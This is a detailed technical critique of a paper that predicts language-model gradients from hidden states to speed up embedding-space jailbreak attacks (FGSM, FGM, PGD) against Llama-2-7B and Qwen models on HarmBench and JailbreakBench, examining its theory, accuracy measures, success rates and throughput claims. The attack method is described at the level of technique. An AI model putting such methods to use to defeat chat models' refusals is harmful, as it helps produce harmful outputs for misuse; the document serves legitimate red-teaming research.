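Ciosek and colleagues justify the choice of a linear map with a theorem about idealised networks. The theorem combines several results about what happens as layers become infinitely wide.

In a network whose weights are independent random numbers with zero mean, the input to each unit is a sum of many small random terms. By the central limit theorem, this sum approaches a Gaussian distribution as the layer below gets wider. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) extends this argument to many layers. In the limit of infinite width, the network's outputs at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution, so the network is a Gaussian process. Its kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between the outputs at fixed inputs x and x′, taken over the random weights.

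Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, worked out what training does to such a network. Their neural tangent kernel (NTK) is

Θ(x, x′) = Σₚ (∂f(x)/∂θₚ) · (∂f(x′)/∂θₚ)

where f is the output and the θₚ are the weights. It measures how much a small training step on x′ changes the output at x. Jacot and colleagues proved that in an infinitely wide network, this kernel doesn't depend on the random draw of the weights and stays constant during training. Under a squared-error loss, the output after training time t is then

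fₜ = f* + e^(−tΠ) (f₀ − f*)

where f₀ is the initial function, f* is the function to be learned, and Π is a fixed linear operation built from the kernel. Because fₜ is a linear function of f₀ plus a constant part, it is Gaussian whenever f₀ is. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, also conclude that the trained network's predictions follow a Gaussian process. Their result is exact only at infinite width, though they found that networks of practical size behaved much like their linear approximations.

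The gradient is jointly Gaussian with the output because a derivative is the limit of [f(x + h) − f(x)]/h, and any linear combination of jointly Gaussian numbers is Gaussian. Kim and Yang (2023), in *An Infinite-Width Analysis on the Jacobian-Regularised Training of a Neural Network*, proved this for fully connected networks before training. They also showed that the covariance between the derivative at x and the output at x′ is the derivative of k(x, x′) with respect to x.

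If a hidden state H and a gradient G are jointly Gaussian, a standard formula gives the average of G among all draws of the weights that produce the same H:

E[G | H] = μ_G + Σ_GH Σ_HH⁻¹ (H − μ_H)

Here μ_G and μ_H are the means, Σ_GH is the covariance between G and H, and Σ_HH is the covariance of H. The prediction has the form AH + b, with A = Σ_GH Σ_HH⁻¹ and b = μ_G − Aμ_H. No other function of H, linear or not, has a lower mean squared error.

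FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, and the sign of each coordinate's average gives the largest expected first-order gain in the score, even when it isn't the most likely sign. Suppose that among cases with the same hidden state, one coordinate of the gradient is +0.1 nine times out of ten and −1 once. The average is −0.01, so the predicted sign is negative, which is wrong 90% of the time. To first order, a step of −ε lowers the score by 0.1ε in nine cases and raises it by ε in the tenth, for an average gain of 0.01ε. A step of +ε lowers the score by 0.01ε on average. For Gaussian gradients, the sign of the average is also the most likely sign.

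The formula applies at each input separately. If the means or covariances vary with x, each input has its own A and b, and an attacker can't use one fit for all of them. Ciosek and colleagues therefore assume that the process is stationary, so that covariances depend only on the difference x − x′. As an illustration, they construct an embedding from sines and cosines with random frequencies and coefficients. Shifting the input has the same effect as rotating the coefficients, which doesn't change their distribution. Every input therefore has the same means and covariances, and so the same A and b. Ciosek and colleagues do not claim that real transformers are stationary.

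Even the best possible average can be far from the gradient in any particular case. The prediction is exact only if

Cov(G, G) − Σ_GH Σ_HH⁻¹ Σ_GHᵀ = 0

When H and G are single numbers with correlation ρ, the left side is (1 − ρ²) times the variance of G, so a correlation of 0.6 leaves 64% of the variance unexplained. With many coordinates, the condition also fails whenever the gradient varies in more independent directions than the hidden state has coordinates. Exact prediction is therefore probably impossible for an image classifier with hundreds of thousands of inputs and a few thousand activations in its last hidden layer. Counting coordinates doesn't rule it out for a language model that predicts token by token, since a token's embedding and its hidden state usually have the same number of coordinates.

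In the first version of their paper, Ciosek and colleagues claimed that the linear prediction was exact in the wide-network regime. In the revised version, they claim that the conditional average is exactly linear, and they add the condition above for when the prediction itself is exact.

### A network with an exactly predictable gradient

The revision includes a small model that meets the condition. The input is a single number x, the features are φ(x) = (cos x, sin x), and the two outputs are H = Bφ(x), where B is a 2 × 2 matrix. Training changes only B. Each output has the tangent kernel cos x · cos x′ + sin x · sin x′ = cos(x − x′), which doesn't depend on B, so the kernel stays constant during training without the need for infinite width.

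The derivative of (cos x, sin x) is (−sin x, cos x), which is Jφ(x) for the matrix J with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). The derivative of the outputs is therefore BJφ(x). If B is invertible, φ(x) = B⁻¹H, and so

dH/dx = BJB⁻¹H

If B has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), then its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), and BJB⁻¹ has rows (3, −5) and (2, −3). The table shows checks of the formula at two inputs.

| | x = 0 | cos x = 0.6, sin x = 0.8 |
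|---|---|---|
| Outputs H | (2, 1) | (2, 1.4) |
| Derivative, calculated directly | (1, 1) | (−1, −0.2) |
| First row of BJB⁻¹ times H | 3 · 2 − 5 · 1 = 1 | 3 · 2 − 5 · 1.4 = −1 |
| Second row of BJB⁻¹ times H | 2 · 2 − 3 · 1 = 1 | 2 · 2 − 3 · 1.4 = −0.2 |

The first output is 2 at both inputs, but its derivative is 1 at one and −1 at the other, so an attacker who saw only that output couldn't tell whether it was rising or falling. Seeing the second output as well would let the attacker tell, because the two outputs together determine cos x and sin x.

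An attacker who didn't know B could find the matrix by regression. If x is spread evenly around the circle, Cov(G, H) is ½BJBᵀ and Cov(H, H) is ½BBᵀ, so the formula for A gives BJBᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹ = BJB⁻¹. A network with a different B has a different matrix, so a matrix fitted to one network doesn't carry over to the other. Ciosek and colleagues say the example is restricted and gives no guarantee for other networks in the NTK regime or for fits to a finite sample.

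### When the best prediction is zero

The theorem does not determine how large Σ_GH is. For an ordinary wide random network with a stationary kernel, calculation shows that Σ_GH is zero.

Besides the Gaussian limit, the calculation uses a result from Jacot and colleagues, who prove that the outputs of a wide network before training become independent Gaussian processes with the same kernel. Let H₁, …, Hₙ be such units, each with kernel ψ(x − x′), and let G be the gradient of a weighted sum c₁H₁ + … + cₙHₙ with fixed weights.

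1. The covariance of two numbers doesn't depend on their order, so ψ(r) = ψ(−r) for every r. A differentiable function with this symmetry has zero slope at r = 0.
2. The covariance between ∂Hⱼ/∂xᵢ and Hⱼ at the same input is the derivative of ψ(x − x′) with respect to xᵢ, taken at x′ = x. This is the slope of ψ at zero, so it is zero.
3. The derivative of Hⱼ depends only on Hⱼ, so it is independent of every other unit and its covariance with them is also zero.
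4. G is a weighted sum of the gradients of the Hⱼ. Its covariance with every unit is therefore zero, and so A = Σ_GH Σ_HH⁻¹ = 0.
5. The constant b equals the average gradient μ_G, which is the gradient of the average output. The average output is the same at every x, so b = 0.

The optimal predictor in this setting always returns the zero vector. An FGSM step along the sign of this vector does not change the input, and the predictor explains none of the gradient. The theorem still holds, because zero is a linear function of H with constant coefficients and no other predictor has a smaller squared error.

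Steps 1 and 2 are well known in the theory of random functions. *Asymptotic laws for the spatial distribution and the number of connected components* (2015) includes the lemma that a smooth Gaussian function with constant variance is independent of its gradient at the same point. When the mean is zero, the idea of the proof is that constant variance makes the average of H² the same everywhere, so the derivative of that average, which is twice the average of H · ∂H, is zero. *Some New Random Field Tools for Spatial Analysis* (2008) notes that constant variance is a much weaker assumption than stationarity. Slightly relaxing the stationarity assumption therefore doesn't make the prediction useful.

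Yang (2020) proved in *Tensor Programs III* that the activations of a randomly initialised network become independent of its weights as the layers get wider, under a definition of independence designed for random matrices. Because the backward pass computes the gradient by multiplying by those weights, this result also suggests that the activations alone reveal little about the gradient.

### What the zero result does not cover

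The calculation relies on independent units. The covariance between two different units need not be symmetric in r, as *Cross-Covariance Functions for Multivariate Geostatistics* (2015) explains for measurements that vary over space, so its slope at zero can be nonzero. The sine-cosine embedding of Ciosek and colleagues has this property. Its components come in pairs, and each component's derivative is proportional to the other component in its pair. If the hidden state were the embedding, a linear map could recover the gradient exactly.

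However, adding a wide random network on top of the embedding removes the advantage. The kernel of the units above depends on the dot product of the embeddings at x and x′, which is a sum of terms (u² + v²) · cos(ω · (x − x′)), where u and v are one pair's coefficients and ω is its frequency. This sum is symmetric in x − x′, and the units above are independent in the infinite-width limit, so the best prediction is zero again. For the advantage to remain, a dependence between units has to persist up to the layer that the predictor reads. This may well happen in real networks, which have finite width and trained weights.

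Many networks aren't stationary even before training. In a fully connected network, the variance of a unit grows with the length of the input, which breaks step 2, but this makes the gradient only slightly more predictable from the hidden state. In a network without biases whose units output the positive part of their input (ReLU units), multiplying the input x by a positive number multiplies the output Y by the same number. The best prediction of the gradient is then Y · x/‖x‖², which points along the input or directly against it. The hidden state therefore predicts only how the output responds to scaling the whole input, not how it responds to changes in other directions, and the coefficients of the prediction depend on x.

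Training changes the covariances as well. Consider one output, f(x) = u cos x + v sin x, where u and v start as independent standard Gaussian numbers. Its variance is 1 everywhere, and its value at a point tells us nothing about its slope there. Now train it to output y at x = 0. This sets u to y and leaves v at its random starting value. At any x where sin x isn't zero, the output h then determines v, and therefore the slope:

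f′(x) = h · cos x/sin x − y/sin x

At x = 45°, the slope is h − 1.41y, and at x = 135°, it is −h − 1.41y. Training has made the gradient at a known input perfectly predictable from the output, but the coefficient of h has opposite signs at the two inputs, so no single A works for both. Ciosek and colleagues acknowledge that even if the kernel is stationary before training, the coefficients may not be constant afterwards.

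The average gradient also varies with the input once the network has learned something. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) derives adversarial perturbations directly from an explicit formula for the average trained function in the NTK regime. The formula requires the kernel and the training data but no hidden state.

The most important difference between the theorem and the attack is that the theorem averages over random initialisations of the network for a fixed input, whereas the attacker has one trained network and fits the predictor to many prompts. Ciosek and colleagues state in the revision that their expectations are over initialisations, not over prompts for a single network.

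The model H = Bφ(x) shows that the two averages can give opposite answers. If the four entries of B are independent standard Gaussians and x is fixed, then H and G = BJφ(x) are independent, because φ(x) and Jφ(x) are perpendicular unit vectors. The best prediction of G from H is then zero, as in the calculation above. But for any particular invertible B, multiplying H by BJB⁻¹ gives the derivative G exactly at every x. An attacker with one network can learn that matrix from data, whereas averaging over all possible networks removes the relationship the attacker would use.

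The zero result shows that the wide-network theorem gives very little reason to expect gradient prediction to succeed, because the theorem also covers cases where the best predictor is useless. The method could still work on real models, but the case for it depends on the experiments and on how trained networks happen to behave.

### The best linear fit for one network

The revised paper also has a simpler result that applies directly to a single trained network. Let H and G be the hidden state and the gradient for a prompt drawn at random from some distribution. If their variances are finite and the covariance matrix of H is invertible, then

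A = Cov(G, H) Cov(H, H)⁻¹ and b = E[G] − A·E[H]

give the lowest mean squared error of any linear map with a constant term. This requires no Gaussian distributions, stationarity or infinite width.

The proof is the standard one for least squares. With this A and b, the error G − AH − b has zero mean and zero covariance with every coordinate of H. Now take any other linear prediction CH + v. Its error is the old error plus the difference between the two predictions, and that difference is itself a linear function of H, so the cross terms average to zero. This leaves

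error of the other prediction = error of the best one + E‖(A − C)H + b − v‖²

where both errors are mean squared errors. The last term can't be negative, so no linear prediction does better.

The fit only approximates this optimum, because the attacker has a limited number of prompts and the ridge penalty shrinks the coefficients. It also minimises the weighted error over pairs from original and perturbed inputs together, so it may not minimise the error for original prompts alone.

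Even the best linear map can predict the gradient poorly. Suppose the hidden state is a number h spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the gradient is h² − 1/3. The hidden state determines the gradient completely, but their covariance is zero because positive and negative values of h cancel out. The average gradient is also zero, so the best linear prediction is zero for every prompt. A quadratic predictor would make no errors. Ciosek and colleagues accept that a nonlinear predictor may do better when the states and gradients aren't jointly Gaussian.

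## How accurate the gradient has to be

Even the best linear predictor gets part of the gradient wrong, so an attacker needs to know how much error an attack can tolerate. There are two common measures of accuracy. Sign agreement is the share of coordinates in which the surrogate gradient has the same sign as the exact one, and random signs score 50% on average. Cosine similarity compares the directions of the two vectors:

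cosine = (ĝ₁g₁ + ĝ₂g₂ + … + ĝₙgₙ) / (‖ĝ‖ · ‖g‖)

where ĝ is the surrogate and g is the exact gradient. A first-order calculation shows how much of an attack's effect survives at a given accuracy. Tests on image classifiers broadly fit this calculation, but one result on a language model seems to contradict it.

### The cost of a wrong sign

To first order, FGSM with the exact gradient raises the score by ε times the sum of the |gᵢ|. If the surrogate has the wrong sign in coordinate i, the step lowers the score by ε|gᵢ| there instead of raising it by that amount, so the error costs twice the coordinate's contribution. Let p be the share of signs that are right. If the errors have nothing to do with the sizes of the coordinates, the right signs contribute a share p of the full effect on average, and the wrong ones take away a share 1 − p:

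effect of the surrogate step / effect of the exact step = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

With 75% of the gradient signs right, the step has half of FGSM's effect. With 60% right it has a fifth, and with 50% it has none.

*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) gives a formula that accounts for the sizes of the gradient's components. If w of the n signs are wrong, the effect is ε · [n·a − (a + b)·w], where a is the average |gᵢ| among the coordinates with the right sign and b is the average among those with the wrong sign. When a equals b, this reduces to 2p − 1 times FGSM's effect, where p is the fraction of signs that are right.

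The four-input classifier from the first section shows how much the sizes of the derivatives can matter. The derivatives of its score are 1.0, −2.0, 0.5 and 1.5. FGSM at ε = 0.2 lowers the score by 1.0, and a fall of 0.6 is enough to change the answer. A surrogate with any one sign wrong has a sign agreement of 75%. If the wrong sign is in the third coordinate, the score still falls by 0.8 and the attack succeeds, but if it is in the second, the score falls by only 0.2 and the attack fails. The average fall over the four possible errors is 0.5, which matches the formula.

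FGSM with a surrogate gradient acts, to first order, like exact FGSM with a smaller ε, namely (2p − 1)ε, where p is the sign agreement. The accuracy an attack needs therefore depends on how far the exact step exceeds the effect needed to change the answer. If the exact step has five times the needed effect, a sign agreement of 60% is enough. If the exact step only just succeeds, a single wrong sign can make the attack fail. Each input has its own threshold, so across a varied set of inputs the success rate should fall gradually as the surrogate gets worse.

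For FGM, a step of length ε along the surrogate raises the score by ε · ‖g‖ · cosine, and a step along the exact gradient raises it by ε · ‖g‖, so the ratio is the cosine. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) defines the quality of a gradient estimate using nearly the same quantity, the inner product of a unit-length estimate with the exact gradient.

The two measures can differ widely. Suppose the surrogate for the four-input classifier is (−0.1, −2, −0.1, −0.1). Its cosine with the exact gradient is 0.67, because it gets the largest coordinate right, so an FGM step has two-thirds of the full effect. But three of its four signs are wrong, so an FGSM step meant to raise the score would lower it, by a fifth as much as exact FGSM would raise it.

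In high dimensions, a surrogate that gets 60% of the gradient's signs right contains a lot of information about the gradient. Inception-v3, for example, takes an input of 268,203 numbers. At that size, a random vector matches 50% of the gradient's signs on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, and its cosine with the gradient is typically around 0.002.

### From cosine to sign agreement

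Under a simple assumption, either measure determines the other. Suppose that each pair (gᵢ, ĝᵢ) comes from a Gaussian distribution with zero means and correlation ρ. With many coordinates, the cosine is then close to ρ. After rescaling, the pair can be written as

g = z₁ and ĝ = ρz₁ + √(1 − ρ²) · z₂

where z₁ and z₂ are independent standard Gaussian numbers. Think of (z₁, z₂) as a point in the plane, equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The sign of g changes across one line through the origin and the sign of ĝ across another, and the angle between these lines is arccos ρ. The signs differ only when the point falls in one of the two wedges between the lines, which together cover a share arccos(ρ)/π of all directions. This gives

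p = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

The table gives the sign agreement between the predicted and true gradients at several cosine similarities, and the share of FGSM's effect this would give if sign errors were independent of the size of the gradient's components.

| Cosine | Sign agreement p | 2p − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 63% | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 70% | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 0.59 |
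| 0.9 | 86% | 0.71 |

Real gradients may not be Gaussian, so these figures are only a guide.

If the Gaussian model is right, the last column understates the effect of FGSM with a surrogate gradient. The column assumes that sign errors are equally common in large and small coordinates, but under the Gaussian model they are mostly in the small ones, where a little noise can flip the sign. The average of g for a given ĝ is ρĝ, so the average of g · sign(ĝ) is ρ times the average of |ĝ|, which after rescaling equals the average of |g|. The surrogate step therefore has a share ρ of the effect of exact FGSM, the same as for FGM. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.4 would keep 40% of the effect instead of 26%, and an attacker could match exact FGSM by using an ε 2.5 times as large.

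With some exact gradients held back from the fit, one can measure the first-order effect directly, without assumptions about where the errors fall. The measure is the sum of gᵢ · sign(ĝᵢ) divided by the sum of |gᵢ|, which weights each coordinate by the size of its exact gradient. For FGSM, this would be more useful to report than either sign agreement or the cosine.

In an attack with several steps, an earlier gradient can also be a fairly accurate surrogate for the current one. Ilyas and colleagues followed a multi-step attack on 1,000 ImageNet images and found that gradients at successive steps typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, which corresponds to a sign agreement of about 86%. An attacker using PGD could therefore compute an exact gradient at some steps and reuse it for the next few. The similarity was measured on images with small steps, and may be lower for language models.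 FGSM can't reuse gradients this way because it takes only one step.

### Image classifiers with corrupted signs

Ilyas and colleagues tested how errors in the gradient affect a single FGSM step. They computed the exact gradient for 1,000 random ImageNet images, kept a chosen percentage of its signs and replaced the rest with random ones. They chose which signs to keep either at random or by taking those of the largest coordinates. The step size was 0.05 for pixel values between 0 and 1.

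The classifier got more than 60% of the images wrong even when only a random 20% of the gradient's signs were kept and the rest were replaced at random. Half of the random replacements are correct by chance, so about 60% of all the signs were correct. To first order, the step had a fifth of the effect of FGSM at ε = 0.05, the same as an exact step with ε = 0.01. That is still larger than the 0.007 that Goodfellow and colleagues used to fool a large ImageNet classifier, which makes the high success rate less surprising. For many images, an ε of 0.05 is several times larger than necessary, so the attack can succeed even when most of the step has no effect.

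The 60% may include images that the classifier misclassified even without an attack. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly repeated the test and counted only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, which were 792 out of 1,000 for their ImageNet classifier. Their curve looked much like the original, so including initially misclassified images probably makes little difference to the conclusion.

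Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly also ran the test on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a limit of 0.3 per pixel for MNIST and 12 on a scale of 0 to 255 for CIFAR-10. On all three datasets, the right signs for the largest 30% of coordinates were enough to fool the classifier on about 70% of images. With the other signs random, about 65% of all the signs are right, but the large coordinates have more effect. If the coordinates were Gaussian, the largest 30% would account for 58% of the sum of the |gᵢ|, and the step would have 58% of FGSM's effect. If all coordinates were the same size, it would have 30%. They found that the sizes were fairly similar, so the true figure may be closer to 30%.

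The attack tolerates fewer errors when the limit on the change is tighter. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly repeated the test with Euclidean limits, spreading the change evenly over all coordinates. This allowed a change per pixel of about 0.11 instead of 0.3 on MNIST, and about 2.3 instead of 12 on CIFAR-10. Success fell sharply on both datasets, and on CIFAR-10 even a step with every sign correct failed on 32% of images. The percentage of correct signs an attack needs therefore depends on ε and the model.

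All of these classifiers were undefended. An attack on an adversarially trained model would probably tolerate fewer errors in the gradient at the same ε, because even the exact step has less effect on the model. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly attacked such models with a different method, SignHunter. It starts with a guess at all the gradient's signs, flips them in ever smaller blocks, and keeps each flip that does not lower the loss. With up to 5,000 queries per image, SignHunter reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained MNIST classifier to 91.47%, while PGD with 5,000 exact gradients reduced it to 89.71%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 47.16% for SignHunter and 45.71% for PGD with 200 exact gradients.

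An attacker who keeps correcting imperfect signs can thus come within two points of exact gradients on a robust model. FGSM with a predicted gradient makes no corrections, so we can infer little from these results about how well it would do. But even PGD left most of the MNIST images correctly classified, and a single step with 40% of its signs wrong is unlikely to make the model misclassify them.

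The errors in the image tests also differ in kind from those in gradient prediction. In the image tests, the wrong signs are random and independent, so their effects mostly cancel out. A predictor's errors can follow a pattern, such as always leaving out whatever is specific to one prompt. Two surrogates with the same sign agreement may therefore move the model in quite different directions, some of which may matter for reasons that the gradient of the score doesn't capture.

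### When the less accurate gradient does better

One result for FGM on Qwen2.5-3B suggests that the gradient's accuracy alone doesn't determine whether an attack succeeds. Ciosek and colleagues used HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two public collections of harmful requests for testing whether chat models refuse.

On JailbreakBench, FGM succeeded on 8.0% of prompts with the exact gradient and on 22.0% with the predicted one. To first order, a step along the predicted gradient never changes the score more than an exact step of the same length, so the predicted gradient shouldn't succeed more often. On HarmBench, the exact gradient succeeded more often, as expected, with 6.1% against 3.4% for the predicted one.

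Chance could explain much of this. The JailbreakBench percentages and their confidence intervals fit a test on about 50 prompts, which would make 8.0% and 22.0% equal to 4 and 11 successes. The 14-point difference is only about twice its standard error. With six attacks, three models and two collections, there are 36 such comparisons between predicted and exact gradients, so one difference this large could easily be luck. The order is reversed on HarmBench, which any other explanation would also have to account for.

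If the difference is real, one possible cause is the size of the perturbation. Ciosek and colleagues describe choosing the size that gave the most successful attacks per second with predicted gradients. A predicted gradient with a cosine of 0.4 to the exact gradient needs a step 2.5 times as long for the same first-order effect, so tuning for predicted gradients will tend to favour long steps. If the same step length is then used with the exact gradient, it may raise the score for the wanted output so much that the model stops producing a coherent answer, and an incoherent answer doesn't count as a success.

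A step of the same length changes the score less when the gradient is less accurate, so it overshoots less. However, Ciosek and colleagues say elsewhere that exact FGSM had its own tuned settings in the main comparison, so the exact attack may not have used a step length chosen for the predictor. Comparing each gradient's best result across a range of step lengths would resolve this uncertainty.

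The way FGM divides the perturbation among tokens could matter too. Because the predictor learns from unit-length gradients, it may spread the change more evenly than the exact gradient does. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and the exact gradient is ten times as long at one of them as at each of the rest. An attacker who uses the exact gradient moves that token by 0.71ε and each of the others by 0.07ε. An attacker who first scales the gradient to unit length at every token moves each by 0.1ε. To first order, the even perturbation has 77% of the effect of the uneven one, but it may work better in practice because it never moves one embedding so far that the first-order approximation fails.

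Even when the training targets are unit vectors, least squares makes the predictor's output longer for tokens whose gradient direction is more predictable, so FGM moves those tokens furthest. They may include the fixed markers that a chat system puts around every prompt. An attack using exact gradients, scaled token by token, would show how much of the advantage comes from scaling alone.

The predicted direction may also work better for the attacker than the exact gradient. The gradient is computed from a score that measures support for a chosen output, but the attack's success depends on whether the model's full answer is harmful. Some of the prompt-specific part of the gradient may raise the score without making the model more likely to comply. A predictor averages over many prompts and mainly keeps what their gradients have in common. If the common part is what weakens refusals, leaving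 out the rest would lower the cosine and raise the success rate.

In that case, the average gradient might work as well as the predictor, as with universal perturbations. Ciosek and colleagues do not report this baseline for the attacks on embeddings. They also do not report one with random perturbations of the same length, which would show how much of the success comes from simply disturbing the model.

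If the model samples its answers at random, running the unchanged prompts a second time would also help. The test includes only prompts that the model refused without an attack, and it may have refused some of those by chance.

A comparison across predictors also suggests that accuracy and success are only weakly linked. Ciosek and colleagues plotted success against cosine similarity for predictors on Llama-2-7B and found a noisy relationship, and they recommend choosing settings by success rate directly. This makes sense for an attacker, but success rate is less useful for judging whether the predictor has learned the gradient, since it can rise for any of the reasons above.

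### Mixing in some of the exact gradient

A more direct test of accuracy is to improve the predicted gradient by degrees and watch what happens to success. Ciosek and colleagues did this for FGSM on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-2-7B by mixing the two gradients:

g_mix = (1 − α) · ĝ + α · g

They tried seven values of α, from 0 (the pure prediction) to 1 (the exact gradient). They kept all other settings at the values they had tuned for the predicted gradient.

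The attack success rate jumped between α = 0 and α = 0.1, then stayed roughly flat. For Llama-2-7B on JailbreakBench, it rose from about zero to about 6%, matching the exact gradient. The paper concluded that FGSM tolerates a lot of noise in the gradient as long as sign agreement stays above a threshold, but collapses below it.

The experiment can't establish a threshold in sign agreement, because α is a poor measure of accuracy unless the lengths of the two vectors are known. The predictor's output is at most about one unit long at each token, while the exact gradient can have any length. If the exact gradient is much longer, a mixture with α = 0.1 consists mostly of the exact gradient. The table shows the results at α = 0.1 when the prediction starts with a cosine of 0.4. The Gaussian formula is used to convert cosines into sign agreement.

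| Length of the exact gradient relative to the predicted one | Cosine of the mixture with the exact gradient | Sign agreement |
|---|---|---|
| No mixing (α = 0) | 0.40 | 63% |
| 1 | 0.49 | 66% |
| 2.5 | 0.59 | 70% |
| 10 | 0.86 | 83% |
| 100 | 0.997 | 97% |

If the predicted and exact gradients are equally long, the jump in success follows a small gain in accuracy, so a threshold is at least plausible. But if the exact gradient is 100 times as long, α = 0.1 already gives nearly the exact gradient, and the flat part of the curve only shows that nearly identical attacks succeed equally often. Scaling the exact gradient to unit length first only partly solves the problem. Least squares tends to shrink uncertain predictions, so a predictor with a cosine of 0.4 might return vectors of length 0.4, which corresponds to the row for 2.5.

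The jump on JailbreakBench is also harder to interpret because the sample is small. With 50 prompts, 6% is three successes. An attack with a true success rate of 3% would fail on all 50 prompts about 22% of the time, so a result of zero doesn't show that the attack has stopped working.

The predicted gradient's low success on those prompts can also be explained without a general threshold. Exact FGSM succeeds on only about 6% of them, and probably only narrowly, so a surrogate with a fraction of its effect would fail on most of that 6%. To test for a threshold properly, one would scale both gradients to the same length at each token, measure the sign agreement of every mixture, and plot success against sign agreement instead of α.

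## Speed and success against FGSM and PGD

Ciosek and colleagues tested predicted gradients on three language models with published weights: Llama-2-7B from 2023, Qwen2.5-3B from 2024 and Qwen3-4B from 2025. They chose models from different years so that the degree of hardening against misuse would vary. All three are small (the last part of each name gives the approximate number of weights in billions), so the results may not carry over to much larger models.

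The requests come from HarmBench and JailbreakBench. For each request, the attack changes the prompt's embeddings within a fixed limit, the model writes an answer, and an automatic judge decides whether the answer is harmful. Ciosek and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused without an attack. Of the 320 requests in HarmBench's test set, this seems to have left 309 for Qwen3-4B, 294 for Qwen2.5-3B and 280 for Llama-2-7B. The paper gives these counts for JailbreakBench, but that test set has only 100 harmful requests, and the counts match the HarmBench results to one decimal place. For instance, 39 successes out of 309 is 12.6%, and 72 out of 294 is 24.5%.

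The speeds below are based only on the time spent producing the perturbation, not on the time spent fitting the predictor, writing the answer or judging it.

Ciosek and colleagues tuned the predicted attack on separate requests, choosing the settings that gave the most successful attacks per second. The success rates are therefore not necessarily the highest that a linear predictor could reach. For example, reading the hidden state at a layer twice as deep would roughly halve the speed, so it would increase successful attacks per second only if it more than doubled the success rate.

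### One step on HarmBench

The table compares FGSM with exact and predicted gradients.

| Model | Gradient | Success rate | Perturbed inputs per second | Successful attacks per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Exact | 12.6% | 5.1 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | Predicted | 6.8% | 60.5 | 4.11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Exact | 24.5% | 6.3 | 1.54 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Predicted | 11.6% | 73.4 | 8.49 |
| Llama-2-7B | Exact | 18.6% | 7.4 | 1.37 |
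| Llama-2-7B | Predicted | 15.4% | 47.4 | 7.28 |

FGSM succeeded about half as often with predicted gradients as with true gradients on the two Qwen models, and 83% as often on Llama-2-7B. The drop in success rate is about four times its standard error on Qwen2.5-3B and about two and a half times on Qwen3-4B. On Llama-2-7B, FGSM succeeded 43 times out of 280 with predicted gradients and 52 times with true gradients, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

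The paper's headline figure, a 532% increase in throughput, comes from the first two rows (4.11/0.65 − 1 = 5.32). It is the increase in successful attacks per second on Qwen3-4B, the largest among the three models. The same calculation gives about 450% for Qwen2.5-3B and 430% for Llama-2-7B. The Qwen3-4B figure is based on only 39 successes with exact gradients and 21 with predicted ones. Treating the two counts as independent gives a 95% interval of about 280% to 950% for the increase.

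Ciosek and colleagues report that predicted gradients produce 5 to 12 times as many successful attacks per second across all attacks and models, but their detailed results don't support that range. On Llama-2-7B, FGM rose only from 0.74 to 1.01 successes a second, a factor of 1.4, because its success rate fell from 10.0% to 2.1%. Training the predictor on unit-length gradients may have caused this drop, since FGM uses the relative lengths of the gradients at different tokens. But on Qwen2.5-3B, FGM kept slightly more of its success rate than FGSM did. FGSM with a random start behaved much like plain FGSM. With predicted gradients, it succeeded on 8.1% of requests for Qwen3-4B and 16.4% for Llama-2-7B, compared with 11.0% and 18.6% with exact gradients.

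The gain in successful attacks per second also depends on leaving the model's answers off the clock. Suppose that writing and judging an answer takes t seconds per attempt. The number of successes per second is then

success rate / (time per perturbation + t)

On Qwen2.5-3B, a perturbation takes 0.159 seconds with the exact gradient and 0.014 seconds with the predicted one. Once t exceeds about 0.12 seconds, the exact gradient gives more successes per second, because the time saved by predicting the gradient no longer makes up for the extra failures. This threshold is 0.19 seconds for Qwen3-4B and 0.52 seconds for Llama-2-7B. Language models generate answers one token at a time, so all but very short answers usually take longer than this unless the attacker processes many prompts at once. The measured speedup therefore matters most to someone who can use perturbations without checking each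 one.

### Backward pass and early exit

The predicted attack is faster because it skips the backward pass and stops the forward pass early. In a separate controlled run on Qwen2.5-3B, Ciosek and colleagues read the hidden state at layer 9 of 36, so the attack needed a quarter of a forward pass.

Exact FGSM takes the equivalent of two forward passes, or three if the software also computes the weight gradients. The expected speed-up is therefore

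2 ÷ ¼ = 8 or 3 ÷ ¼ = 12

Dropping the backward pass speeds up the method by a factor of two or three, and the early exit speeds it up by a further factor of four. The measured speed-up on Qwen2.5-3B was 73.4/6.3 = 11.7.

The higher count of three passes also fits the other two models. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers too, and its speed-up was 11.9. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers and a speed-up of 6.4, which matches three passes with an exit at layer 15 (3 × 32/15 = 6.4). Layer 15 is one of the six layers Ciosek and colleagues tried. Two passes would require an exit at layer 10, which they did not try. If the attack on Llama-2-7B read a deeper layer, that might also explain why it lost less of its success.

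The fit suggests that the exact attacks spent time computing weight gradients they didn't need. If so, switching those gradients off would make exact FGSM up to 1.5 times as fast, and the 532% would shrink to about 320%. However, a backward pass can take twice as long as a forward pass for other reasons, such as the time the software takes to start each operation. Checking the source code would settle this, but the paper doesn't link to any. All the measurements come from the team that proposed the method.

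Operation counts are also an unreliable guide to running time. In *Gradient Prediction with Control Variates in the Cheap-Forward Regime*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025) describe a different gradient predictor for use in training that repeats the backward pass in low-precision arithmetic. By counting matrix products, they estimated that it would take at least as long as about three forward passes, but it took as long as about twelve on models with 410 to 774 million weights.

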